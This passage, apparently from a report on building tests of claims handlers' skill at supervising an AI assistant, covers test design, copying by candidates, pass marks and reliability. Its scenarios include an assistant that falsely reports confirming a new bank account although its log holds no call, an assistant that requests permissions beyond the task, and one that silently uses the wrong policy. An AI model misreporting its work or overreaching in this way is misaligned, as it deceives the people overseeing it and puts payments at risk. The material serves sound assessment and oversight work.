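| The assistant requests access to read this file, write to the claimant, pay up to €6,000 on this claim, pay other claims, raise its own payment limit and delete documents | Granting the first three and refusing the rest | Granting all six, or refusing one that the task needs |
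| After the first payment, the employer writes that the claimant returned to work after six weeks | Pausing the second payment because of the letter | Letting the approved plan run |
| The claimant is still owed two weeks' money | Keeping the first payment and changing the second to €1,200 | Continuing, which overpays by €2,400, or restarting, which pays the first €2,400 again |
| An email asks for the second payment to go to a new account, and the assistant reports that it has confirmed this with the claimant, but its log contains no message or call | Opening the log and holding the payment until someone confirms the account | Paying on the strength of the report |

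A handler who misses the employer's letter would never reach the decision about the amount, so the tester records the miss, shows her the letter, and lets her carry on.

Someone who distrusts everything could still score well on these four decisions, so the tester needs a second claim that looks similar but has nothing wrong with it. In this one, the employer's letter confirms the ten weeks and the log contains the claimant's reply about the new account, so the handler should let both steps go ahead. Across the two claims, a handler who always holds the payment gets two of the four points for the letter and the account, and so does one who never holds it. A handler has to read the letter and the log to get all four reliably.

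Dissanayake and colleagues' results also suggest choosing the order of tasks carefully. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. The second figure comes from only six people, so the drop is uncertain. But a tester who puts the false report straight after an obvious failure may be testing the handler when she is most alert.

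One pair of claims is not enough to grade anyone. An insurer may also decide that some mistakes, such as paying an unconfirmed account, should fail a candidate regardless of her other scores.

### What existing instruments cover

Verí found no validated test for individuals that covers all the skills needed to supervise an agent. The list has seven skills, including the four scored in the scenario. The other three are keeping the review of work separate from its production, preventing parallel agents from interfering with one another, and clearly showing any failed or skipped checks when finishing a task.

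This finding applies only to the 24 publications in the review. Verí searched outward from an earlier review, stopped on 17 August 2026, and classified the instruments without a second person checking the judgements. Some of the instruments cover parts of the list of seven skills. The list comes partly from Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews, and nobody has shown that the skills form a single ability.

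*Looks Fine to Me*, which came out after Verí's search, gives a fuller account than the earlier tests of how people check an agent's work. But it doesn't score permissions or recovery, and it includes only two hidden faults per person, which is too few for an individual result. In November 2026, Peh and colleagues cited Verí's finding and added that they had found no published validation of the commercial coding tests that now let candidates use an AI assistant.

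The largest of these studies to observe people using agents on realistic work is Shao, Wang and colleagues' *CollabSkill* (2026). They recruited 93 American workers with an average of 9.6 years' experience and gave them tasks from their own occupations, such as producing a spreadsheet or a slide deck. They paired each worker at random with one of five agents for each task. Two AI graders scored the finished work from 0 to 100, and the researchers modelled the score as

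Session score = agent's skill + worker's skill + random error

Because most people worked with several agents, the model can separate the two kinds of skill. If one worker does well with every agent and another does badly with the same agents, the model attributes the difference to the workers.

The researchers also ran the agents alone on the same tasks, with instructions written by an AI researcher. The top quarter of workers beat the agent alone 74% of the time, and the bottom quarter only 27%. Some of that gap is inevitable, because the researchers estimated the workers' skill from the same sessions, about four per person. People's scores also rose with the number of useful behaviours in their logs (a correlation of .262), which is better evidence that skill matters, though it explains only about 7% of the variation in scores. The number of messages they sent didn't predict their scores.

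Working with the agents also raised people's trust in them. Trust rose by 1.03 points among the half who scored lower on how well they worked with the agents, and by 0.16 points among the higher-scoring half.

CollabSkill grades what people deliver, which makes it a poor test of supervision. A handler who gave the assistant access to every claim in the company would lose no points if the final letter was good. Shao and colleagues also warn against using their scores to screen or evaluate individual workers. The session records could still help researchers build a supervision test. According to Collaborative Gym's *Enabling and Evaluating Human-Agent Collaboration*, the team released them in August 2026, so others can search them for moments when people stopped an agent or accepted a false report.

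### The objection to reviewing every step

One Reddit user in Mittal and colleagues' collection described watching over most of an agent's actions, which took several times longer than doing the work alone. A supervision test must not reward this much checking. Dissanayake and colleagues write that exhaustive review "would forfeit the point of delegation". For example, suppose a claims handler needs 30 minutes to process a claim by hand. Instructing the assistant takes her five minutes, and the assistant then takes 20 steps. If she spends a minute approving each step, she uses 25 minutes in total and saves five. If she instead spends three minutes checking the amount and three checking the account, she uses 11 minutes and saves 19.

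Full review is impossible for some work. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 with coding agents. Asking for approval at every step may also make each approval less meaningful. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that constant requests can produce "habituation, fatigue, and superficial consent". A handler who has approved 18 harmless steps may then approve a payment without checking it.

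Applying the checking rule to actions, a test should therefore reward people for checking the steps where a mistake would do serious damage or be hard to reverse, and for letting the agent carry out the others unchecked. As with summaries, a time limit should rule out checking everything, and the tester should give no points for the number of approvals, messages or clicks. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who fixed the fault spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, so a tester who counted activity might have ranked the two groups in the wrong order. The time limit shouldn't be too tight, because people who fixed the fault took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

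People can't always see in advance which steps matter. The assistant might find two policies in the file, pick the wrong one while sorting documents, and never mention it. The payment would then match the calculation, even though both relied on the wrong policy. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a benchmark for monitors that search an agent's records for consequential choices of this kind and locate the evidence. If such a monitor works well enough, the handler could use it to decide where to look, and the test would score whether she opens the evidence it identifies. Without one, she should check a few routine steps at random, as she does with summaries. The tester should also hide some of the faults in routine steps, or candidates will learn to check only the payment.

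## Building a test in which the AI may be used

If an insurer simply collected tasks like these, gave them to its handlers and added up the marks, nobody could say exactly what the total measured. One way to avoid this is *evidence-centred design*, which researchers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, developed in the 1990s. Test designers first decide what they want to be able to say about a person, then what would count as evidence for it, and only then write the tasks. Zieky (2014), in *An introduction to the use of evidence-centered design in test development*, considers the method most useful in areas where test developers have little experience, and supervising AI is one of them.

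### From the job to the tasks

The insurer first has someone watch handlers work to learn what the job involves. Experienced handlers also grade a few hundred of the assistant's summaries against the original documents. The grading produces a list of the assistant's real mistakes and how often each occurs: wrong dates, misread handwriting, missing operations, and exclusion clauses that don't apply. Without this list, testers would plant the mistakes they find easiest to imagine.

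The next step is to write down the statements that the insurer wants to make about a person. Test designers call these statements "claims", but that word has another meaning in insurance. Zieky considers a statement clear if someone can imagine evidence that would settle it. "She understands AI" fails this check, so the insurer needs a more specific statement, such as "Given thirty files and time to open ten, she opens the ones where a mistake is likely or expensive".

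Each statement then needs an argument of the form "if X, then Y, because Z". In Zieky's example, an aspiring firefighter drags a 200-pound dummy 45 feet through a smoke-filled hallway within a time limit (X). This is partial evidence of the strength and speed the job requires (Y), because the task reproduces physical parts of the job under realistic conditions (Z). For the claims handler, pausing a payment after the employer's letter arrives (X) is evidence that she notices when an approved plan no longer fits (Y), because the letter arrives unannounced among other post, as real letters do (Z). If the test software displays a red banner when the letter arrives, Z is false, and pausing the payment shows only that she noticed the banner.

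Practical limits can force the designers to revise their plan. A test limited to one hour has room for fewer tasks, which provide less evidence and support fewer statements about the people tested. Zieky points out that changing the plan is much cheaper before anyone has written the tasks.

The insurer also has to decide whether its statements are about the handler alone or the handler working with the assistant. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered maths, physics and moral reasoning questions, first alone and then with a chatbot. Solo ability and ability with AI were related (a correlation of .64 where solo ability was measured most precisely), but at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI was not predictable from solo ability. A test without AI would therefore rank some people wrongly on their ability with AI. The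 study used quiz questions and older models, so the exact percentage may not carry over to claims work.

### Three formats

A *situational judgement question* describes a problem at work and has the person choose what to do. An example is "The assistant reports that it has confirmed a new bank account, but its log contains no call. What do you do?" *Situational Judgment Tests*, guidance from the US Office of Personnel Management, classes such questions as low-fidelity simulations because nobody performs the task. Writers usually start from real incidents, and experts in the job decide which answers are best and worst. The weakness for this purpose is that the question reveals the missing call, which the handler would have to notice herself at work.

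In a scripted task, every candidate gets the original documents and the same summary of them, with errors planted in it. The candidate has to read the summary and check it against the documents, but the materials don't respond to anything she does.

In a live work sample, the test-taker handles a claim with a working assistant. OPM's *Work Samples and Simulations* warns that work samples can be expensive to build and run, need people to observe or rate candidates, and become outdated when the tools change. Its example of an outdated test is a typing task on a typewriter, and an AI assistant can change far more often than office typewriters did.

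| | Situational judgement questions | Scripted output with seeded errors | Live work sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Low: she picks from a list of actions | Medium: she checks real documents, but nothing responds | High: the assistant responds to what she does |
| Cost | Lowest: experts write the questions and software marks them | Medium: experts must also grade real summaries and plant errors | Highest: software, simulated payments, markers and fresh trials after updates |
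| Repeatability | High, until the questions leak | High, until the files leak | Lower: the assistant may behave differently for two candidates |
| Best use in this job | Rules, and whose decision something is | Forecasting failures, finding errors, accepting or rejecting advice | Setting permissions, stopping the assistant, recovering from mistakes |

A more realistic test doesn't necessarily predict job performance better. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports average correlations with job performance of .33 for work samples, .26 for situational judgement tests and .40 for tests of job knowledge. The older figure for work samples was .54. Earlier researchers had over-corrected for studies often including only people who already have the job. These averages cover many occupations and don't isolate skill with AI,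 so they can't settle which format an insurer should use. But Sackett and colleagues also found that measures specific to a job tend to predict performance better than general measures of ability or personality, which favours writing questions about insurance claims.

### The Navy robotics course

In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) compared general and job-specific questions in a US Navy robotics training programme. They gave 13 trainees an existing AI-literacy test, found many of its questions outdated or irrelevant to the job, and rewrote it for a second group of 13. The second group and five people who had not taken the course also took a multiple-choice test set in naval scenarios. In one scenario, an AI predicts landing-gear failures, but the engineers' reports used to check it contain only vague entries such as "mechanical issue". Test-takers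 have to work out how the vague entries affect the AI.

Trainees improved on the short quizzes that followed each unit, but their scores on the general tests didn't rise significantly. The researchers then compared the scores of ten people with their results on practical tasks:

| Practical task | Correlation with the rewritten general test | Correlation with the scenario test |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining their choices in writing | .24 | .70 |
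| Selecting and labelling images to train an AI | .43 | .61 |
| Collecting and organising photographs | .51 | .39 |

The scenario test predicted two of the three tasks better, but only ten people took part, so the correlation of .70 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .1 to .9. The paper calls both of the higher scenario correlations significant, though .61 falls just short of significance on a standard two-sided test. It also describes the general test as the better predictor of the written explanations, which contradicts its own table.

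Even if the advantage is real, Bogart and colleagues don't know whether it came from the naval setting or from questions that required more analysis. The difference would matter to an insurer, which could buy analytical questions but would have to write questions about claims itself. AI specialists wrote the naval scenarios without help from naval experts, so scenarios written by people who know the job might have worked even better.

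The Navy study also shows why it helps to pilot a test. The researchers removed one question because trainees did worse on it after the course, and the most common "wrong" answer seemed plausible to the researchers themselves. The insurer should try every task on a few excellent handlers and a few new ones before any score counts. If the excellent handlers keep giving the same wrong answer, the answer key may be wrong.

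### When the assistant can take the test itself

However realistic the test, a candidate given a live assistant may paste in the task and submit the reply. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, people working alone got 55.5% of the questions right and GPT-4o alone got 71%, so someone who copied its answers unread would have outscored the average person working alone. Adjusting for how well the AI did alone on each question reduced the variation in people's estimated ability with it by about 47%.

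The AI company Anthropic has had this problem in its own hiring. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes a test for engineers who make code run faster on AI chips. More than 1,000 candidates took it and were allowed to use AI. By May 2025, over half of them would have done better by giving the whole task to Claude, Anthropic's model. A newer version of Claude then beat almost all of them within the time limit. Hume rewrote the test to start where that version struggled. This worked for several months, until another version matched the best human score.

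Hume considered requiring candidates to do much better than Claude alone. But Claude worked so fast that candidates might have spent their two hours trying to understand what it had already done. Hume eventually switched to puzzles in a tiny, peculiar programming language, and regretted the loss of realism. Such puzzles may be acceptable for finding talented programmers, but the insurer can't use them, because a handler's score on one would be poor evidence that she opens the surgeon's letter.

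### The AI floor

In November 2026, Peh and colleagues proposed a way to measure the problem. In their institute's commercial test, the SIAA Standard, candidates do tasks from many professions with an AI assistant on the screen. The *AI floor*, c, is the success rate on a test item for someone who submits the AI's output unchanged.

Let F be the chance that a candidate can do the part of the task that needs a person. If she can, she passes. If she can't, she copies the AI and passes with probability c. Her overall chance of passing is

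P = F + (1 − F) × c = c + (1 − c)F

Suppose c and F are both 0.5. Out of 100 candidates, 50 can do the human part, and 25 of the other 50 pass by copying, so 75 pass. If everybody had copied, 50 would still have passed, so only 25 of the 75 passes, a third, depended on skill.

The item also keeps only a third of its *information*, which is the statistical measure of how precisely an item locates a person's ability. Write F′ for how steeply F rises with ability. With no AI floor, the item's information is

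F′² / [F(1 − F)]

With a floor, the chance of passing rises less steeply, at (1 − c)F′, and the information becomes

(1 − c)² F′² / [P(1 − P)]

Since 1 − P equals (1 − c)(1 − F), dividing the information with a floor by the information without one leaves (1 − c)F / P. And since (1 − c)F is the same as P − c,

Share of information kept = 1 − c / P

With c = 0.5 and F = 0.5, that is 1 − 0.5 / 0.75, or one third. The insurer would need three such items to learn as much as it would from one that the AI could never pass:

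| AI floor | Information kept when F = 0.5 | Items needed to replace one with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 54% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 3.0 |

The loss is worse for weak candidates. With the same floor of 0.5, an item keeps only about 9% of its information about someone whose F is 0.1, because nearly all of her passes come from copying. The loss would most affect an employer that mainly wants to identify people who need training.

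As Peh and colleagues acknowledge, real candidates mix strategies, edit the AI's reply a little, and sometimes fail tasks they could do, so they don't divide neatly into those who do the human part and those who copy. The formula is still a useful warning that an item with a high pass rate may measure very little about the people who passed it.

### Measuring the floor before anyone takes the test

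Testers can estimate the AI floor without any candidates. They paste the task into the assistant, mark the reply as if a person had submitted it, and repeat. If the true floor were 10%, the chance of no passes in 29 independent runs would be 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, so 29 runs without a pass put the floor below 10% with 95% confidence. The SIAA Standard's developers currently screen each item with five runs, which, if none passes, only put the floor below about 45% at the same confidence level.

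A candidate who copies from the AI may do better by pasting the task in pieces, or by relaying each new message as it arrives, than by pasting the whole task at once. The floor should be the success rate of the best effortless strategy, so the tester has to try several. Testing three strategies with the same overall confidence requires 39 clean runs of each.

Between 24 and 30 October 2026, Peh and colleagues ran about 700 such simulations while designing 16 questions and a shorter set of tasks. Many familiar ways of making a task harder did not affect the AI's performance. It identified two conflicting figures in the materials in all 10 runs, did a multi-step calculation correctly every time, and corrected all the errors in a draft when it also had the source.

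That last result matters for the claims handler, because a capable assistant may spot the wrong date for her if she can paste in the summary and the surgeon's letter. At work, that would be sensible, and the insurer should probably have software do it on every file. The insurer should then test handlers on the errors that remain.

Without the help of follow-up questions, ten of the 16 questions screened out a candidate who simply pasted the task into the AI. Only three of those ten worked against the strongest copying strategies in every condition. Some of the others had depended on recurring mistakes by the AI that proved unstable. On one item, the model left in a fault in nine out of ten runs, where a careful person would have removed it. After the team added six facts to the materials, which made no difference to the human part of the task, the model left the fault in only four out of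 ten runs.

In November, the team also graded 155 plain copies of 12 questions. One reached the passing standard, 85 reached only a basic standard for correct and safe work, and 69 fell below that. A pass rate under 1% is encouraging, but with only about 13 copies per question, even a question that no copy passed could have a floor of about 20%. The grading also covered only plain copying.

All these results come from one model, and the team's own AI assistant marked the 700 runs. The team also revised questions against that model until they passed the screen, so the final versions may look better than they are. Peh and colleagues have a commercial interest in showing that such a test can work, although most of their findings make it look harder to build.

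### Keeping a part for the person

Some tasks can't be completed just by copying the model's answers, however capable the model is. If a letter arrives 20 minutes into the test, a candidate who pasted in the file at the start won't have included it. A pasted reply also won't stop a payment if the candidate has to press a button to stop it. Verí similarly suggests changing one premise partway through the task and seeing what the person does. But a candidate who passes the new letter on to the assistant may still get good advice, so the tester has to simulate that case too.

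The tester can also switch the AI off. In Peh and colleagues' design, the candidate submits her work, the software locks it, and she answers short questions about it without help. For example, she might have to explain why her letter reduces the second payment. An answer is right if it describes her work correctly, even if the work is wrong, because the markers have already penalised that mistake. Programming teachers have tested students in a similar way. In one study that Peh and colleagues cite, roughly one student in three had trouble explaining programs they had written, and many of those programs had passed all their tests. The questions may favour people who read and write quickly, so the insurer should check whether good handlers who work in a second language lose marks on them.

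The assistant has to stay the same for everyone, so testers *pin* the model by fixing its version and instructions for the whole testing period. Its behaviour still varies from run to run, so each handler needs several live tasks to reduce the effect of luck. After an update, testers have to estimate every floor again and drop the items the AI can now pass. Six added facts were enough to change the AI's behaviour, so each reworded copy of an item also needs its own runs.

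### Marking the work

Markers should judge a letter by what it says, whoever drafted it. The handler is responsible for it either way, and nobody can reliably tell which sentences the AI wrote. Taking marks off for AI drafting would also reward people for rewording good sentences. Markers can still use the session record to check other things, such as whether she sent medical details to a tool the insurer had not approved.

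Peh and colleagues break each judgement into yes-or-no points, such as "the letter gives the correct end date". An automated marker can then do much of the marking, but language models tend to favour text they generated, so the marker should come from a different model family than the assistant. Some human markers are stricter than others, and their standards drift. A sensible arrangement is to have people mark a sample of the same work, compare the results, and refer any point the software marks with low confidence to a person. Peh and colleagues have so far checked their automated marker on only a few records, so they can't yet say how well it agrees with trained people.

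### Setting the pass mark

ETS's *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement* lists eight methods of setting a pass mark. In one of the best known, *Angoff's method*, experts imagine a barely competent person and estimate her chance of earning each point. The pass mark is the sum of their average estimates.

The overpayment scenario and its harmless twin, from the discussion of agents, are worth six points together. The experts' averages might be 0.8 for granting the right permissions, 0.7 for pausing after the employer's letter, 0.6 for correcting the amount, 0.95 for holding the payment to the unconfirmed account, and 0.85 and 0.8 for letting the two harmless steps go ahead. The total would be 4.7, so a person who is only just competent would get 9.4 points out of 12 over two such pairs, and the insurer would require 10.

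The experts have to take the AI floor into account when they set the pass mark. If they think a person who is only just competent could do the human part of an item 60% of the time, and the AI floor is 0.3, her chance of passing the item is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.72. On ten such items, ignoring the floor would put the pass mark at 6 instead of 7.2.

In another approach, the *contrasting groups* method, supervisors divide handlers into those who are competent and those who are not yet, everyone takes the test, and the testers choose the score that best separates the groups. This works for scores that are hard to imagine point by point, such as a forecasting score, but it depends on how well the supervisors judge the handlers. The SIAA Standard has used neither method. It sets its own passing score and checks that score against simulated copiers.

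### When one mistake should be enough to fail

If the insurer adds the marks together, a handler can make up for sending money to the wrong account by writing excellent letters. A *non-compensatory* rule prevents this by setting requirements that good work elsewhere can't offset. Some professional licensing tests include such rules. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment*, discuss errors so central to a profession that a candidate who makes one should not get a licence.

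The difficulty is deciding which errors belong on the list. Peh and colleagues count an error as serious only if it meets four conditions:

- It is in the delivered work or in the recorded use of the AI.
- It would make the recipient act wrongly, or would harm or embarrass the organisation.
- A marker can point to it.
- A competent person working without AI would almost never make it.

Paying an unconfirmed account meets all four conditions for a serious error, but writing a clumsy sentence or slightly overestimating how long a claimant will be off work does not. A serious error caps the result for that task, however good the rest of the work is.

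These rules can easily fail competent people. Suppose a good handler has a 2% chance of slipping at each of ten places where a serious error is possible. If the slips are independent and one is enough to fail, about 18% of good handlers will fail. Requiring a pass in every part has a similar effect. Someone with an independent 95% chance of passing each of six parts will pass all six only about 74% of the time.

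Peh and colleagues encountered this when they graded whole simulated tests. With one task per area, a single careless fault failed the area and therefore the test. With two shorter tasks per area, the careless fault averaged out, but leaking private information still failed the candidate, which is roughly what an employer would want. The two-task design has not been tried on real candidates, and Verí, who proposes similar rules for workplace tests, treats them as untested. Before relying on such rules, an employer would need to find out how often they wrongly pass or fail people.

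### A specimen test for the claims handler

The insurer could combine these pieces into a test that takes a little over five hours, split between two mornings. The pass mark for the live claims comes from the experts' estimates above. The other pass marks are examples, and the insurer would have to set its own after a pilot.

| Part | Ability | Task | Score | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forecasts (60 minutes) | Limitation-awareness | Estimate the chance that the assistant will summarise each of 40 files correctly, without seeing the summaries | Brier skill score | 0.20 |
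| 2. Choosing checks (20 minutes) | Verification | Choose which 10 of 30 files to compare with the originals, given the size of each claim | Worthwhile checks chosen | 8 of 10 |
| 3. Finding errors (75 minutes) | Verification | Check 60 statements against the originals; 15 are wrong | Sensitivity (d′), with the criterion reported beside it | 1.5 |
| 4. Decisions (80 minutes) | Reliance | Decide 40 claims, see a recommendation for each, decide again and give a reason | Correct final decisions, with the reliance measures beside them | 32 of 40 |
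| 5. Live claims (60 minutes) | All three | Supervise the assistant on two pairs of claims, one of each pair with faults and one without | Points for permissions, pausing, correcting and continuing | 10 of 12 |
| 6. Questions with the AI off (15 minutes) | Understanding of her own work | Explain the letters and payments from part 5 | Correct answers | 6 of 8 |

Only part 5 has a live assistant. In the other parts, candidates see fixed outputs or none, so they have no assistant to paste a task into. The errors in part 3 come from real summaries, and the insurer includes only those that remained after the assistant checked its own summary against the file. Some of the true statements should look surprising.

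The ten files worth checking in part 2 are three large handwritten claims, three large typed ones and four small handwritten ones. The other 20 files are small typed claims. A handler who goes only by claim size will find six or seven of the ten and fail.

Finding the AI floor for Part 4 takes no simulation. The assistant is right on 30 of the 40 claims, so someone who accepts every recommendation scores 30. The pass mark has to be higher than 30, and the files have to contain enough evidence for a good handler to reach it. Markers score the handler's reasons separately.

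For part 5, the testers simulate three kinds of candidate who make no effort: one who approves everything, one who pastes the instructions into the assistant at the start and does what it recommends, and one who relays each new message to it. If any of them passes in 39 runs, the testers revise the claims and start the runs again. A separate program inserts the assistant's false report about the bank account, because the assistant can't be relied on to make one. Candidates fail the whole test, whatever their other scores, if they release money to an unconfirmed account or send a claimant's medical details to anyone who shouldn't have them.

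Here is a report for one candidate, Eva:

| Part | Eva's result | Needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forecasts | Skill score 0.38 (Brier score 0.131; always predicting the average gives 0.21) | 0.20 | Reached |
| 2. Choosing checks | 9 of 10 | 8 | Reached |
| 3. Finding errors | Corrected 12 of 15 errors and altered 4 of 45 true statements; d′ 2.07, standard error 0.44; criterion 0.26 | 1.5 | Reached |
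| 4. Decisions | 33 of 40; took good advice in 7 of 9 cases and resisted bad advice in 5 of 7 | 32 | Reached |
| 5. Live claims | 11 of 12 | 10 | Reached, with a serious error |
| 6. Questions with the AI off | 7 of 8 | 6 | Reached |
| **Whole test** | **Released €1,200 to an unconfirmed account** | **No serious errors** | **Not passed** |

The report should also record the date, the assistant's version and the time allowed.

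Eva did not pass, although she reached the pass mark in every part and would have passed comfortably on her total marks. The only point she lost in the live claims was for the payment. When part 6 asked for her evidence that the claimant had confirmed the new account, she wrote that the assistant had reported it. She earned the point for that answer because it accurately described what she had done. Her trainer can also see from it that she treated the assistant's report as proof and never opened the log, which she needs to work on before she retakes part 5 with new claims.

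## What a test score can and cannot show

Suppose Eva retakes the live claims with new files, holds every unconfirmed payment, and passes the whole test. Her manager concludes from about five hours of testing, on two quiet mornings, that she will use the assistant competently on thousands of claims over several years.

The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats validation as a chain of inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. Peh and colleagues use his scheme to list what their own test has yet to prove. For Eva, the chain looks like this:

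1. Eva's score reflects how well she used the assistant during the test.
2. She would do about as well on other claims of the same kind.
3. She would do about as well in her daily work.
4. Therefore she will use the assistant competently at work.

Kane calls the three premises scoring, generalisation and extrapolation. A further step leads from the conclusion to a decision, such as letting Eva pay claims without a second signature. Evidence for one premise gives little support to the others. If two markers agree on every point of Eva's letter about a shoulder, that supports the scoring premise, but she might still write a poor letter about a back injury.

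### Does the score reflect her use of the assistant?

If Eva was a nurse before she joined the insurer, she might notice a missing operation because she knows how surgeons treat a torn tendon, even if she knows nothing about the assistant. Psychometricians call this *construct-irrelevant variance*, meaning differences in scores that come from something other than the ability the test is meant to measure.

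Peh and colleagues try to prevent it by putting every fact a task needs into the materials, so candidates can do the work without knowing the job. The insurer could do the same by attaching a medical glossary and the full policy. *On the measurement of competency* takes the opposite view of tests based on real work, arguing that people combine many abilities when they do a job and that separating those abilities distorts the performance that matters most.

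Which view is right depends on what the insurer wants to claim about Eva. If it wants to claim that she will handle injury claims well with this assistant, her medical knowledge belongs in the score, because she will use it every day. If it wants to claim that she understands the assistant, or that she could use it equally well on travel claims, the tester has to separate her medical knowledge from her understanding of the assistant.

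One way is to test people both with and without AI. Suppose two handlers, Farah and Greg, each decide 40 claims alone and 40 similar claims with the assistant, and the tester assigns the files at random:

| | Alone | With the assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 34 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Greg | 24 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Greg gained 11 correct decisions from the assistant and Farah gained one, but that doesn't make him better at using it. He would have gained six by accepting every recommendation, while she made only six mistakes without it. Each of them, working with the assistant, made five more correct decisions than the assistant alone. The insurer should therefore look at all three figures instead of ranking people by their gains. The first column also shows that Greg would make far more mistakes than Farah if the assistant were unavailable.

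Riedl and Weidmann use a more elaborate version of this comparison. Their model gives each person one ability for working alone and another for working with AI. It also gives each question a separate difficulty in each condition, so that nobody looks skilled just because the AI made a question easy. This model was more accurate than one with a single ability per person at predicting answers not used in fitting, by about five standard errors. That is good evidence that ability with AI is partly a separate trait.

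It is uncertain how separate ability with AI is from ability alone. In the full sample of 667, the two correlated at .34, which means ability alone accounts for about 12% of the variation in ability with AI. Among the people who answered six questions alone instead of three, the correlation was .64, which raises that share to 41%. Riedl and Weidmann also make no claims about individuals, because three or six questions are too few to measure one person's ability reliably, so their study doesn't show an insurer how to score Eva.

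The trait doesn't seem to be a talent for copying the AI's answers. People who did well with AI on questions it could solve by itself also tended to do well with it on questions it couldn't (correlation .80, 95% interval .53 to .96). People whose prompts took account of what the AI knew and didn't know also did better with it, though they had no clear advantage when working alone.

The results were different for an AI that only gives advice. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed earlier experiments in which 1,621 people answered questions, some of them with an AI's recommendation and explanation but no chance to talk to it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people working alone. People also differed in how readily they deferred to the AI, in some tasks almost as much as in judgement. A high score on such a test can therefore come from deferring to an AI that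 happened to be right. In one part of her test, Eva decided 40 claims with a recommendation for each, so her final score there should be read alongside the two reliance measures.

The AI floor shows how often someone could pass by copying, but even a careful candidate's score depends partly on what the assistant happens to do in her session. It might mention the employer's letter to one candidate and not to the next, who would then have to notice the letter herself. Peh and colleagues treat this randomness as a separate source of error. The tester can't estimate its size from candidates' scores, because each candidate sees only one run of each task, but can do so by giving the assistant the same inputs many times. If the assistant mentions the letter in three of ten replays, earning the point for noticing it depends partly on luck, and the tester should revise the task.

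### Would she do as well on other claims?

Even within one job, people who do well on one task often do badly on another. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, analysed hands-on tests of American military personnel and schoolchildren. In the Marine Corps, two examiners watched 150 riflemen do 35 tasks, such as installing a field telephone, giving CPR and measuring distances on a map. In the Navy, 26 machinist's mates did 11 tasks in a ship's engine room.

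Some people did better overall and some tasks were harder for everyone, but the largest source of variation was that the ranking of people changed from task to task. This *person-by-task* variation made up 60% of the total in the Navy and 55% in the Marine Corps. Adding more tasks would have made the scores more dependable, but adding more examiners would have done little because they hardly differed from one another.

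A standard formula shows by how much. If one task has reliability r, a test made of k similar tasks has

Reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A single task in the engine room had a reliability of .19. If the insurer's live claims were like that, the results would be:

| Live claims | Reliability | Time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .19 | 15 minutes |
| 4 | .48 | 1 hour |
| 10 | .70 | 2½ hours |
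| 17 | .80 | 4¼ hours |

Eva's test has four live claims. With a reliability of .48, the standard error of one person's score is about 72% of the standard deviation among candidates, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.4 standard deviations either way. Two handlers with similar scores could easily swap ranks if they were tested on four other claims. The riflemen's test was worse. Shavelson and colleagues estimate that it would need 35 tasks to reach a reliability of .80.

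Making the claims more alike might reduce the problem, but Shavelson and colleagues object that the test would then represent the job less well. They also found that performance varies even across similar tasks. When children had to work out what was inside six sealed electrical boxes, a child's success varied a good deal from box to box.

The rest of Eva's test is less exposed to this problem because it samples many small cases instead of a few long ones. She forecast the assistant's success on 40 files, checked 60 statements and decided 40 claims. But these counts can overstate how much the test covers. If all 60 statements came from six files, and Eva happened to know a lot about two of the illnesses, the test would be closer to six tasks than to 60. The insurer should take the statements from as many files as it can.

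A bad result also may not mean that a person is weak at that kind of task. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a follow-up to the 1993 work, describes an objection by Cronbach, Linn, Brennan and Haertel that most people take each task only once, so nobody can tell whether they were bad at the task or just did it badly that day.

One small study in the 1993 report separates lasting differences between pupils on particular tasks from differences that change with the date. Twenty-six pupils did two science tasks in May and again in October. Differences that depended on the task but stayed the same on both dates made up 32% of the variation in scores. Differences that depended on both the task and the date made up 59%. A pupil might have done well at testing paper towels in May and badly in October, while another did the reverse. If claims work is similar,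 Eva's trainer should see whether she mishandles another back claim on a different day before sending her on a course about back injuries.

### How precise is a short test?

A score from a small number of test items is also imprecise. If a handler catches 8 of 10 planted errors, the share she would catch out of thousands of similar errors could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

The limits come from asking which true rates would make her result surprising. Someone who catches 44% of errors in the long run would catch eight or more out of ten only about one time in 40. Someone who catches 97% would catch eight or fewer about equally rarely. The 95% interval contains every rate between those two. It shrinks slowly as the test gets longer:

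| Errors caught | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| 12 of 15 | 52% to 96% |
| 40 of 50 | 66% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

Eva caught 12 of 15 errors. Her measured sensitivity was 2.07, above the insurer's pass mark of 1.5. With a standard error of 0.44, her true sensitivity could be as low as 1.2. The test is good evidence that she can tell errors from correct statements, but weaker evidence that her true sensitivity is above the pass mark.

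Some people will pass by luck. The assistant is right on 30 of the 40 decisions, and the pass mark is 32. A handler who has a 75% chance of getting each claim right is no more accurate than the assistant, but she would reach 32 about 30% of the time. Raising the pass mark to 34 would reduce that to about 10%, but it would also fail more good handlers. Only a longer test would reduce both kinds of mistake.

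These intervals account only for chance variation in which errors a person catches. They apply to real work only if the planted errors are a fair sample of the assistant's real ones and the handler checks as carefully at work as she did in the test.

### Would she do as well at her desk?

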